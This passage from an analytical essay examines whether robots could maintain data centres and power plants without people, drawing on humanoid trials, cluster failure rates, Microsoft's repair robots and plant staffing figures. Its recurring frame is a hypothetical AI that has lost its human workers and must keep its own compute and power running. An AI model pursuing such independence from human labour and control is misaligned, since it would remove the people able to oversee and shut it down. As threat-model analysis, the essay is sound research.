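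In the BMW trial, the robot's forearm failed most often, because Figure had to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space that heats up. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* explains that a circuit board in the forearm handled communication between the main computer and the wrist. Figure changed the design so that the main computer controls the wrist motors directly, which improved cooling and reliability. Engineers make most machines dependable this way, by running them until a part breaks and then removing or strengthening it.

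Few lifetimes have been published for humanoid hands or individual motors, but Agility Robotics has given one for its whole two-legged warehouse robot, Digit. The company, which had to file its finances with US regulators before going public in November 2026, assumes that a Digit will last five years and reports that its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

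The five-year lifetime planned for a Digit is still a guess. Working from the same filing, the investor Santosh Sankar estimated that a Digit must work about 330 hours a month to cost no more than a warehouse worker (Sankar 2026, *Agility Robotics*). That is nearly 20,000 hours over five years, and all Digits together have worked little more than three times that. Agility also wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025. Most of its equipment is robots at customers' sites, and Sankar suspects that it retired older models early. The filing gives no reason, and any retired robots may have been obsolete rather than worn out.

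Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each robot, which also hints at how reliable the robots need to be. If a technician's visit cost $1,000, that budget would cover 15 visits, with nothing left for parts or software. A robot working 330 hours a month would then have to run for at least 260 hours between visits to stay within budget.

### Battery runtime

Unlike a fixed arm, which draws power from the wall, a walking robot has to carry a battery. Lee said a typical humanoid prototype runs for an hour or two. Agility Robotics announced in 2025 that the battery in its Digit robot lasts up to four hours. Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that the company wants the next version to work more than 20 hours a day, using new batteries and rapid charging.

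If each charge still lasted four hours, a robot working 20 hours a day would need five charges a day and have 48 minutes for each, which is demanding but plausible. That is about 1,800 charges a year, and lithium-ion batteries typically lose much of their capacity after 1,000 to 3,000 full charges. Each robot might therefore need a new battery every year or two, which an AI would also have to manufacture.

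Long hours can make up for slow work. A robot that works at 60% of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as one and a half people on eight-hour shifts. The extra hours help with routine jobs, but much less in an emergency, such as when a pump has failed and the temperature is rising.

### What humanoids have done at work

#### Car plants

Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 parts during 1,250 hours at BMW, or about 72 an hour. The parts went into more than 30,000 cars, roughly three per car. The robots took an estimated 1.2 million steps and covered a little over 200 miles, or only about 260 meters an hour. The job mostly tested their arms and hands at a fixed station, with some walking.

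In BMW's trial, the robot was supposed to place more than 99% of parts accurately in each shift, with no human intervention. According to Assembly Magazine, Figure didn't publish data on whether the robot met these targets. At 72 parts an hour, a robot could misplace seven parts in a ten-hour shift and still meet the accuracy target. With three parts per car, up to 3% of cars could then have at least one part out of place.

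BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and in June 2026 it introduced the newer Figure 03 at Spartanburg for sequencing, which means taking parts from containers and arranging them in the order the assembly line needs them. The Robot Report quoted Ulrich Wieland, a BMW vice president, as looking forward to deploying it, while Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* described the work as a test in real production conditions. Sequencing is a good test because the parts vary, which will expose weaknesses in perception and grip. But Humanoid Guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for parts sequencing in US* noted that the announcement omitted the running time, the level of autonomy and the number of robots.

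BMW's Wieland told the New York Times in August that the robots are "still slower than humans," according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. He didn't say how much slower, but added that development was moving quickly.

Other carmakers are at a similar or earlier stage. Mercedes is testing humanoids from the Texas company Apptronik on sorting and handling components, and Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to have robots organize parts for human assembly workers. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. All of these jobs involve moving known parts around a plant rather than doing maintenance.

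#### Digit and its orders

Digit has the longest commercial record of any American humanoid with published figures. Its 65,000 hours come from nine customer sites, with customers including the parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and a Toyota plant in Canada, according to GeekWire. It mainly carries bins and baskets from one fixed place to another. It has moved more than 100,000 of them at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*.

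A count of finished tasks is hard to interpret without a count of failures. If two robots each moved 100,000 bins, one with a 99% success rate would have mishandled about 1,000 and one with a 99.99% success rate about ten. The first would need a person nearby all day, while the second would hardly need one.

Agility's sales suggest that customers are still mostly trying out its Digit robot. The company took in $1.8 million in 2025 and lost $140 million. It plans to rent out each new Digit for $8,500 a month, but Sankar calculated that at that price, its service revenue for the whole year would have paid for only about 25 robots for one month. Nearly two thirds of its sales went to its investors or other related parties.

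Agility also says it has more than $300 million in orders for the next version, Digit v5, all from one customer it hasn't named, for 1,000 robots over three years. According to the filing, as quoted by Sankar, the orders are "subject to the realization of certain contractual milestones, product features and/or specifications". The customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares) as the robots go into service, so it may have ordered partly for financial reasons. Abdullahi (2026), in *Agility’s New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*, reported that early access will begin in the first half of 2027.

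Agility can probably afford to build the robots. It says the parts for each cost about $150,000, or $150 million for a thousand robots. Its stock market listing and related financing raised about $465 million before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026). It is still uncertain whether the robots will perform well enough to meet the conditions.

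The promised features include working beside people without a barrier. Current Digits can't detect people nearby, so at Schaeffler the robot works behind plexiglass. This limitation would matter less at a site with no people.

#### Apptronik, AGIBOT and Xiaomi

GXO has a second, equally conditional humanoid plan of about the same size. It intends to introduce up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years with their maker, Apptronik, which it has worked with since 2024. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that this depends on trials starting in 2027. The companies will assess picking, packing, sorting and bin-carrying separately against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. The first deployment is due in North America in late 2027. If the companies published the targets and results, the trials would be among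 the best evidence available on how humanoids perform at work.

The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT has begun to address the lack of useful measurements. In October 2026 it proposed a metric for how much productive work a robot does, according to The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026). Such a metric would be more informative than the number of robots sold, especially if it subtracted the time people spent helping the robots.

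AGIBOT has also advertised a 24-hour trial in a Shanghai convenience store. According to a sponsored headline that ran beside Crowe's article, six of its G2 robots completed 1,730 tasks, or about one task per robot every five minutes. This rate is hard to compare with a shop assistant's without knowing what counted as a task or how often somebody stepped in.

#### The missing number

None of these companies has published interventions per shift alongside its results, although this is the figure that would say most about whether robots could work without people. The number of people a fleet keeps busy is

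people = robots × interventions per robot per hour × hours per intervention

Suppose 1,000 robots each need help once per ten-hour shift on average, for six minutes at a time. Ten people could look after all of them. A warehouse owner would be very pleased with that and would have little reason to spend heavily on eliminating the last ten jobs. An AI that had lost its human workers would have to eliminate the need for those ten people. Otherwise its robots would stop one by one, and nearly the whole fleet could be idle within a few days.

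The calculation also assumes that the robots are close together. Lee points out that if an AI needs material from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't. Remote operators can cover many sites if the robots only need advice, but they can't do much for a robot that has tipped over in a ditch.

### Waymo, Starship and the last few percent

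Lee expects the last few percent of reliability to take longest. This is plausible because improving from 99% to 99.99% means eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining errors, which become harder to find as they become rarer. If a robot handles 720 parts in a daily shift and gets 99% right, its engineers have about seven failures to study each day. At 99.99%, they have about one every two weeks, and each may have a different cause. A larger fleet partly solves this problem, since 1,000 such robots would still produce 72 failures per shift. But a company has to put the robots to work before it can learn from them, and customers may not want them until they are reliable.

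Waymo is the best case for checking this because it has gone from software that handled 99% of cases to a large commercial service, which took roughly a decade. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, those 270 million miles would take about 13.5 million hours, some 200 times Digit's total working time.

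The same article reported that on November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Waymo did get through the last few percent, so the difficulty Lee describes is not permanent. But its cars, though far safer than human drivers on average, still misread an unusual scene that most drivers would have understood. The errors also came in a group. Robots that run the same software can all make the same mistake, but the formula for compound errors treats failures as independent. A flaw that affected every repair robot at once could be much worse for a data center than the same number of failures spread over a year, because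 no robots would be left to make repairs.

Crash rates don't measure how much human help driverless cars need. A driverless taxi service can be very safe and still employ many people to guide its cars remotely when they need help, and to clean, charge and repair them.

Driving may also be a poor guide to how long repair robots will take, and they could take less time or more. A car at speed can't retry a bad turn, and its mistakes can kill people, so Waymo had to reach an extremely low error rate before it could expand. A robot in an empty server hall can fail to plug in a cable three times and succeed on the fourth. But a maintenance robot has to do hundreds of different jobs with its hands, while a car has one job and only a few controls.

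Lee's other example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at about four miles an hour. He saw them at George Mason University six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a mixture of the engineering needed to make them more reliable and easier to repair, the cost of maintenance workers, and low profit margins.

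This is weaker support for the claim about the last few percent. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough, and a robot that works well but earns little has a business problem more than a technical one. An AI trying to keep its power on wouldn't care about profit margins. But it would have only the robots that people had already found worth buying, and Starship's experience suggests that a working robot can take many years to become common.

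Cotra replies that learning to handle the long tail of rare cases need not take as long when the machine can think. She expects AI to become much better at learning from little experience. A robot facing an unfamiliar fault could then consult textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also expects companies to train robots directly on the physical tasks that hold up chip production, because those are the most profitable to automate. Waymo's engineers spent years teaching a specialized system to drive. A general system that already understood the purpose of a construction closure might not have needed specific training to handle one.

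That argument is strong for tasks that a robot can do badly for a while without serious consequences. These include plugging in cables, provided the robot is gentle, and most of the work that Digit does. The argument is weaker where the first mistake ruins an expensive machine or cuts the robot's own power, because trial and error is then too risky. For those tasks, the AI would have to practice in simulation or on spare equipment, or get it right from the manual. A more capable AI would also still have to use forearms that overheat, although it might detect the rising temperature sooner than the present software does and rest the arm.

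## Repairing data centers

Data centers are probably the easiest part of compute infrastructure for robots to maintain. The floors are flat, the lighting is good, the owner knows where every rack stands, and software already reports most faults. Companies also publish enough about how often AI hardware fails to estimate how much work the robots would have.

### What technicians do

| Equipment | Typical manual work | What makes it hard for a robot |
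|---|---|---|
| Servers and accelerators | Slide out a server, replace a GPU board, memory module, drive or fan, slide it back | Heavy trays, with many cables to disconnect first |
| Network | Reseat, clean or replace transceivers, replace cards and switches, run new cable | Tight slots behind a curtain of flexible cables |
| Liquid cooling | Connect hoses, find leaks, change filters, test and top up the coolant | Stiff hoses, and liquid close to live electronics |
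| Pumps, fans and chillers | Replace seals, bearings, motors and compressors | Heavy parts, stuck bolts, careful alignment |
| Switchgear | Isolate circuits, remove and test breakers, tighten connections | Dangerous voltages, and errors that can black out a hall |
| Backup batteries | Test and replace battery modules | Heavy modules that still hold a charge |
| Generators | Run tests, change oil, filters and starter batteries, check the fuel | The varied work of an engine mechanic |

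Replacing a failed GPU involves several of these skills. Software moves the server's work elsewhere and shuts it down. A technician then unplugs the network cables, disconnects the coolant if the server is liquid-cooled, slides out the tray, replaces the GPU or the whole board that carries it, and puts everything back. Racks can hold 52 units of equipment, which stack to about 2.3 meters. Hong and colleagues note that removing heavy hardware at head height is hard even for a skilled person.

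Coolant hoses usually have quick disconnects, couplings that seal themselves when separated, so the technician doesn't have to drain the whole loop. Connecting them still takes a firm, straight push, and a poor seal can drip coolant onto the electronics.

### How often a large cluster breaks

Companies that train large models count interruptions, the events that stop a training job. Failures are easy to notice during training because thousands of GPUs work in step, so one bad server can halt them all.

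The newest figures from a very large cluster come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about nine interruptions a day across the job. The paper attributes 78% of them to hardware.

The software company Lablup helped run a much smaller cluster of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs in late 2025. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures among 504 GPUs in 55 days. With so few failures, the true rate could easily be 40% lower or 60% higher. The same report gives the older figure for Meta's Llama 3, whose training in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

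The table scales each rate to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers.

| Source of the rate | Failures or interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Per day on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 3.8 | 47 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 29 |
| B200 cluster, 504 GPUs | 4.9 | 61 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 80 |

The last row uses Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Salpekar and colleagues call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. Their rate for 32,000 GPUs, scaled up to 100,000, would give about 29 a day. The larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may explain some of the gap. Meta had also worked hard to isolate malfunctioning GPUs in the smaller job. A range of 29 to 80 failures a day is safer than either number alone.

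Newer chips don't necessarily fail less. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after failures, cites a production study in which Nvidia's H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, perhaps because the H100s have more memory.

Network links seem to fail less often than some calculations suggest. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure within half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. At that assumed lifetime, about 55 links would fail each day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba in which 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, or about two a day for 100,000 links.

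Meta's data support the same conclusion. Switches and cables caused 36 of the 678 interruptions on its 32,000-GPU job, a rate that would be about 1.5 a day on 100,000 GPUs. Neither figure includes every network repair, because a link that occasionally drops data may need a technician even if it never stops a job.

### What software can fix

Many interruptions end without anyone touching the hardware. *Leto* separates failures that need only a job restart on the same machines from those that first require a reset, a repair or a replacement part. Restarting the job was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and for 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. These shares differ too much to average. Software can clear some of the remaining failures by resetting a GPU.

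Nvidia's driver gives many faults a code with a recommended first remedy. Ten of the 17 failures in Lablup's cluster had such a code. The remedy was to restart the program for two of them, reset the GPU for six, and reboot the server for two, so none of these first remedies required a technician. But a reset doesn't repair a worn part. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, in some cases because it had become slow without reporting any error.

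Meta's list of causes gives a rough idea of what interrupts a much larger cluster. Most of the remedies in the table are general expectations, not Meta's records of what it did.

| Cause | Share of interruptions | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% | Reset, then replace the GPU if errors return |
| PCIe devices, including GPUs and drives | 18.0% | Firmware update, reseating or replacement |
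| Communication timeouts | 9.0% | Find the machine that hung, then restart |
| GPU computation | 7.4% | Replace the GPU if errors return |
| Software bugs | 7.1% | Software |
| Server maintenance | 6.2% | Wait, or use another server |
| Operating system faults | 5.8% | Reboot |
| System reboots | 5.6% | Restart the job |
| Wrong numerical results | 5.5% | Find and remove the faulty server |
| Switches and cables | 5.3% | Link repair |
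| Solid-state drives | 4.4% | Firmware update or replacement |
| Everything else | 2.9% | Varies |

Bugs, operating system faults and reboots together make up about 18%, close to ByteDance's share for simple restarts. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, but a single cooling failure can shut down a whole hall, as it did in the Microsoft outage described earlier.

Several interruptions can also come from one broken machine. Meta traced the 37 cases of wrong numerical results to seven servers. Finding each one took several hours to several days, because the hardware kept running while producing bad numbers. Other faults are much easier to trace. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

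Software can detect a bad server, take it out of service and bring in a spare. This keeps the job running but leaves the broken server in the rack. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 working servers, so lasting faults in three servers would have used up the spares.

However, better software can make repairs less urgent. In ordinary training, one failure stops every GPU while the job restarts. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expected to lose 10 of every 18 minutes this way. Its new method stops only the group of GPUs that contains the fault, which raises productive time from 44% to 80%. A failure would disrupt even less work for an AI that used most of its chips to run copies of itself rather than to train new models, since each copy needs only a small part of the cluster. Such an AI could tolerate slow repairs for as long as its spare capacity lasted.

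### Repairs per day

A rough estimate of the manual work is

repairs per day = interruptions per day × share that need hands

*Leto* cites two studies in which restarting failed to clear between 27% and 77% of failures. If 100,000 GPUs have 29 to 80 interruptions a day, those shares imply about 8 to 62 repairs a day. The top of that range is almost certainly too high because it counts resets and repeated failures of the same machine as repairs.

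A more direct check comes from IBM, which saw 2–5% of its AI hardware fail each month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures. If that rate applies to servers, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have 8 to 21 server failures a day. A reasonable working estimate is therefore 10 to 20 server repairs a day, plus a few repairs to network links and any work on the building's power and cooling equipment.

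That isn't much work for such a large machine. If each repair takes a technician two hours, 20 repairs a day take 40 hours, or five eight-hour shifts. Six robots working at a third of human speed could do the same work if each ran for 20 hours a day and could do every kind of repair. Even if the robots failed at only 1% of repairs, they would leave one unfinished about every five days, and a person or another machine would have to complete it.

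At IBM's failure rates, 54–78% of servers would still be working after a year without repairs. An AI could keep running on those for some time if power and cooling kept working. But many of IBM's failures needed repair by the vendor, so a self-sufficient AI would have to run the vendor's workshop as well as replace broken servers in the data center.

### The repair ladder for a failed link

Microsoft chose network links for its first repair robots because links fail often and the same few repairs fix many of them. Hong and colleagues describe a sequence of repairs that gets much harder for robots toward the end.

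| Repair | Why it can work | What robots have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reseat the transceiver | Restores contact on slightly corroded metal and restarts the module | Microsoft's arm does this among real cables |
| Clean the module and fiber end | Removes dirt that blocks the light | Microsoft's cleaning unit does this in a few minutes |
| Replace the module | Removes a worn-out part | A Microsoft arm has inserted a transceiver into a cleared port |
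| Replace the cable | Removes a damaged fiber | Nothing for cables that run between racks |
| Replace the network card, line card or switch | Removes faulty equipment | Unplugging and replugging the connectors only |

When a repaired link fails again, it gets a new repair ticket and a technician has to make another visit. This is especially tedious when the problem is dirt, because a speck on the end of a fiber may cause errors only at a certain temperature or humidity, or when something vibrates. The link can therefore look fine when the technician leaves.

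Technicians can cause faults too. Moving one bundle of cables to reach another can make the neighboring links lose data. Hong and colleagues think robots could do better, because the software controlling a robot can move traffic off the cables before the robot touches them. They also suggest having robots reseat every module on a troublesome switch at quiet times, which would be too much work for people. The researchers expect a finished system to cut the wait for a repair from hours or days to minutes, but the prototypes have not shown this.

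Some newer switches have fewer parts for a robot to reseat. The cloud company Lambda describes an Nvidia switch that seals most of the optical parts inside the chip package. The switch has 18 removable laser modules, each serving eight fiber ports, and four quick disconnects for coolant at the back. Sealing the optics should mean fewer small repairs, but a fault in the sealed part would probably require replacing the entire switch, which no robot has demonstrated.

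### Microsoft's robots

Hong and colleagues built two machines that work together. The first is a small arm whose gripper slides between cables, nudges them apart and takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab without pressing on the fiber. The second is a cleaning unit. To use it, the arm only has to plug in the transceiver with its cable attached.

The cleaning unit detaches the cable, photographs the end of each fiber, cleans any that look dirty with wet and dry methods, checks them again and puts the parts back together. Inspecting eight fibers takes less than 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person. The whole operation, including the arm's work, takes a few minutes. Because the camera never touches the fiber, it is less likely to scratch it than the tools technicians use.

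When the unit can't confirm that a part is clean, it asks for a person. Hong and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

The variety of parts caused most of the difficulty. Data centers use tens of transceiver designs that fit the same slot but have pull tabs of different shapes, colors and stiffness, and some fibers end at an 8-degree angle while others end flat. The researchers gave the robots more flexibility than the original task required so that they could handle parts nobody had planned for. They left out laying new fiber, which would require a robot to thread a long, fragile cable through crowded trays, often over a distance no arm can reach.

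Cables also get in the way of robots that only reseat modules. A single switch can hold 96 transceivers, and a rack can contain hundreds of overlapping cables. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues gave a robot two cameras and had it build a three-dimensional map of the pull tabs and cables. A planning program then searches for a path to the transceiver along which the robot may push cables aside but not drive into them head-on.

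A full scan uses photographs from more than 50 positions and takes a few minutes to process. For quick adjustments, the robot can map the area around one transceiver in seconds from six images. The team counted an approach as successful only if the gripper came within 1 millimeter of its target and held no other cable.

Sarantopoulos and colleagues report high success rates on an easier version of the job. They tested the robot in moderate clutter, with a single row of cables and some space between them, and it pulled each transceiver only partly out before pushing it back. They leave denser racks, where bundles and ties hide the ports, for later work.

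*CRAFT*, the web page of Microsoft's data center robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system. The robot feels for the port with a force sensor and adjusts its position according to the resistance it meets. The page reports a "high success rate" but gives no figure.

In a separate experiment, the team used two robot arms to work among dense cables. One arm slides a chopstick-like tool between the cables to open a gap, and the other inserts a transceiver. The tool pushes cables aside without gripping them, so the robot avoids the hard task of picking a single cable out of a tangle. The method worked in simulation and on real hardware with randomly arranged cables.

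These results are further evidence that a robot can be dexterous enough for most connector work. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, since Microsoft gives no counts of failed attempts, damaged cables or interventions. Microsoft says it wants robots to do much more than connector work, handling hardware from the first assembly of a rack through repairs to its removal.

### A benchmark with one cable

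*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company Analog Devices, provides a more careful measurement. It uses a small copy of the front of a network rack, with rows of ports and a pad for cleaning connectors. Anyone can build the same board for a few hundred dollars.

The robot had to grasp a fiber connector and pull it out, press its end against the pad, and put the connector back in the same port. The researchers first tried conventional methods, in which engineers program each stage separately, on one of the NIST task boards. These methods worked under controlled conditions but failed when the lighting changed, and they needed a lot of reprogramming for each new connector. So the researchers switched to learned policies, training one for each phase of the job on about 100 teleoperated demonstrations.

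Researchers compared six combinations of cameras and other sensors, with 48 trials each. The best combination used ordinary color cameras on the robot's wrist and overlooking the scene, and scored 76%. The baseline, with only the wrist camera, scored 36%. The second viewpoint helped the robot judge depth, which was most useful for finding and gripping the connector. A force sensor in the wrist helped only during insertion.

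The robot did not complete 76% of its jobs, however. The score averages the grasping and insertion phases:

score = (successful grasps + successful insertions) / 96

A score of 76% means about 73 successes out of 96. The five better sensor combinations grasped the connector in 88–98% of trials, or 42 to 47 times out of 48. Subtracting those grasps from the 73 successes leaves 26 to 31 successful insertions. Each successful insertion was a complete success, because a robot could attempt one only after the earlier phases, and cleaning always worked once the robot had the connector. The best robot finished the whole job in about 54–65% of trials. The same calculation gives 12 of 48, or 25%, for the baseline.

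A robot with a 60% success rate would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 99% of the time. But two of the four ports were harder than the others, so a robot that failed at one of them would be more likely to fail there again.

The robot also couldn't detect whether an insertion had succeeded. Its software ended the insertion phase when the gripper had been open long enough, whether or not the connector had gone in. A real repair system could check whether the link came back, which would be a large improvement for little effort.

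These results came from the benchmark's easiest setting. Every other port was empty, partly because the robot's two-finger gripper couldn't have worked among tightly packed ports. The policy also failed when somebody removed a red plastic block from the background, and when the cable along the robot's arm hung differently. He and colleagues concede that the policy was relying on irrelevant parts of the scene. They worked around this by cropping the camera images and holding the arm's cable in place with pulleys. Such reliance would be a serious weakness in a data center, where the view changes whenever someone adds a cable.

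The benchmark probably understates what the best robots could do in late 2026, because it tested small models trained on few demonstrations. The large models described earlier were trained on far more varied scenes. Microsoft's results among real cables also look better, though nobody can compare the two directly without Microsoft's failure counts.

### Robots in working data centers

Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on cabling at its data center campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to a TechRepublic report based on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers. More than a year into the trial, the robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision.

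The company is trying other arms on simpler jobs. A Kinova arm turns servers off and on, and ABB machines at the Prometheus data center in Ohio reseat components. Another device only presses the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer. Most servers have a built-in management chip that can turn them off and on, so using a robot for this mainly helps with equipment that lacks one.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. This is one person's estimate about a system that doesn't work yet, but it suggests that cabling takes up a great deal of some technicians' time. The estimate doesn't measure how hard the other 20% would be to automate, which probably includes the odd jobs that suit robots least.

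Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, though Microsoft had success on a switch for the closely related GB200. The results probably differ because Microsoft showed one switch in a prepared setting, while Meta needs robots to cable whole racks on a live site. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had produced many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution". She may have her own product in mind, but none of the published results contradicts her.

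Inspection is further along than repair, because a robot that only looks can't pull out the wrong cable. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that data center companies want Spot, the four-legged patrol robot, for industrial inspection and mapping as well as patrols. Each robot costs $175,000 to $300,000, and the maker expects it to pay for itself within two years.

*How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026), from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, also rates inspection as closer to ready than repair. It lists leak detection, temperature checks and airflow mapping as nearly ready, along with teleoperated robots that press buttons and open doors. It describes cabling and replacing server parts as still difficult, and in January 2026 it predicted that basic manipulation would arrive in 24 to 48 months.

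Even robots that only move around have trouble in buildings full of equipment. Meta's inventory robots can get stuck at corners and on cables, according to TechRepublic, and they can't work while their batteries charge. Workers have to carry some of them from one building to another.

The strongest results are in construction, where the task hardly changes. According to Data Center Frontier, a robot from DEWALT and August Robotics drilled more than 90,000 holes in data center floors with 99.97% accuracy in position and depth, which would mean about 27 bad holes. It worked up to ten times as fast as the usual methods. These are the companies' own figures from a pilot project, but they fit the pattern that specialized machines do very well when they can repeat one operation thousands of times.

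TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes motorized carts that carry up to 1,500 kilograms, enough to move a rack with its servers still inside. But somebody first has to disconnect the rack's power, network cables and coolant.

### Levels of automation and the jobs still missing

The systems rate roughly as follows on Microsoft's scale from 0 to 4. Microsoft's own researchers judged the levels for its paired machines, and the other levels are estimates from the published descriptions.

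| System | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cleaning unit, loaded by a technician | Cleaning fiber ends | 1 |
| Microsoft's arm and cleaning unit together | Reseating and cleaning | Between 2 and 3 |
| Microsoft's later connector robots | Replugging a GB200 switch, inserting transceivers among cables | 2, in demonstrations |
| Analog Devices' benchmark robot | Cleaning one connector | 2, in a laboratory |
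| Meta's Watney robots | Cabling | 2 |
| Meta's Kinova and ABB arms | Restarting servers, reseating parts | About 2 |
| Spot | Patrol and inspection | Up to 3, but 0 for repairs |
| Meta's rack carts | Moving racks | Up to 3, but 0 for disconnecting them |

None of these companies has shown a robot laying new fiber between racks. Some companies sell robotic patch panels, which rearrange fibers inside a closed cabinet, and Nokia Bell Labs has demonstrated a mobile robot that switches fibers and checks the path. Both work with fibers that people have already laid.

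Nobody has yet published a demonstration of a robot replacing a GPU server from start to finish. This gap is more important than the previous one because GPU and memory faults make up so much of Meta's list. Robots have demonstrated parts of the job, such as unplugging the connectors. They would also have to support a heavy tray as it leaves the rack, open it, replace a board worth tens of thousands of dollars and reconnect the coolant without a leak. Each operation looks feasible for a machine built for it, and a robot could practice on dead servers.

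Robotic repair of power and cooling equipment is at Level 0. No published trial shows a robot replacing a coolant pump, rebuilding a breaker, changing a bank of backup batteries or servicing a diesel generator in a data center. These jobs come up much less often than GPU failures, and most sites have backup pumps and generators, so an AI might be able to postpone them for months. But robots would get little practice at such infrequent jobs, and the machines differ from one site to the next. The backups are also of limited use, because once one pump has failed for good, the next failure could stop a hall of thousands of working servers.

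Meta says it needs more skilled workers. TechRepublic reports that the company has started programs intended to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Many of them will presumably build new data centers rather than repair existing ones, but they are learning the trades in which robots have demonstrated the least ability.

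## Running power plants and the grid

A data center can run on its own batteries and generators for only a short time, so an AI without human workers would also need robots to keep power plants and the grid working. Software already controls most of this equipment from minute to minute. People mainly inspect, maintain and repair it, and some kinds of power plant need far more workers than others.

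### Workers per unit of electricity

New gas plants have small permanent staffs. *Oglethorpe Power Appoints Kiewit as EPC Partner for Monroe County Plant* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1,425-megawatt plant in Georgia that will open in 2029. Its owner is hiring about 30 people to run it, according to Turbomachinery International (2026). A 500-megawatt plant in Moundsville, West Virginia, will employ about 25 people, according to ENR. Both are combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust of gas turbines to make steam for another turbine.

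A nuclear reactor needs many more people than a solar farm. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector* estimates about 600 permanent staff and contractors for 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. The builder Mortenson expects just over 15 permanent jobs at the Darden solar farm in California, which has 1,150 megawatts of panels and enough batteries to supply that much power for four hours.

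| Plant | Permanent staff | Per gigawatt of capacity | Per terawatt-hour a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe County, gas | 30 | 21 | 4 |
| Moundsville, gas | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000-megawatt reactor | 600 | 600 | 76 |
| Darden, solar with batteries | 15 | 13 | 7 |

The last column assumes that each plant produces the average share of maximum output for its type: 55% for combined-cycle gas, 90% for nuclear and 22% for solar. These averages come from 2017 and 2019 US data in a report on power plant employment by the Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2023). A solar farm in sunny California should produce more than 22% of its maximum output.

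Nationwide counts give a different ranking. EPA's factor for solar is 286 workers per gigawatt, more than twice its 133 for combined-cycle gas. But EPA got the solar figure by dividing all jobs in utility-scale solar, including manufacturing and sales, in proportion to spending. The same report lists 4,772 operations and maintenance jobs for 37 gigawatts, or about 129 per gigawatt. That is still ten times Darden's figure, probably because many farms are smaller and traveling repair crews don't count as permanent staff at any one site.

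Gas plants also depend on workers in the gas fields. According to EPA data, there are about eight gas-production jobs for every trillion British thermal units (Btu) of gas. An efficient plant burns about 6.5 trillion Btu to produce a terawatt-hour, so its fuel takes about 50 workers, at least five times as many as the plant itself. Nuclear fuel takes about 11 workers per terawatt-hour. Solar needs no fuel, so it takes the least labor to run, though not to build.

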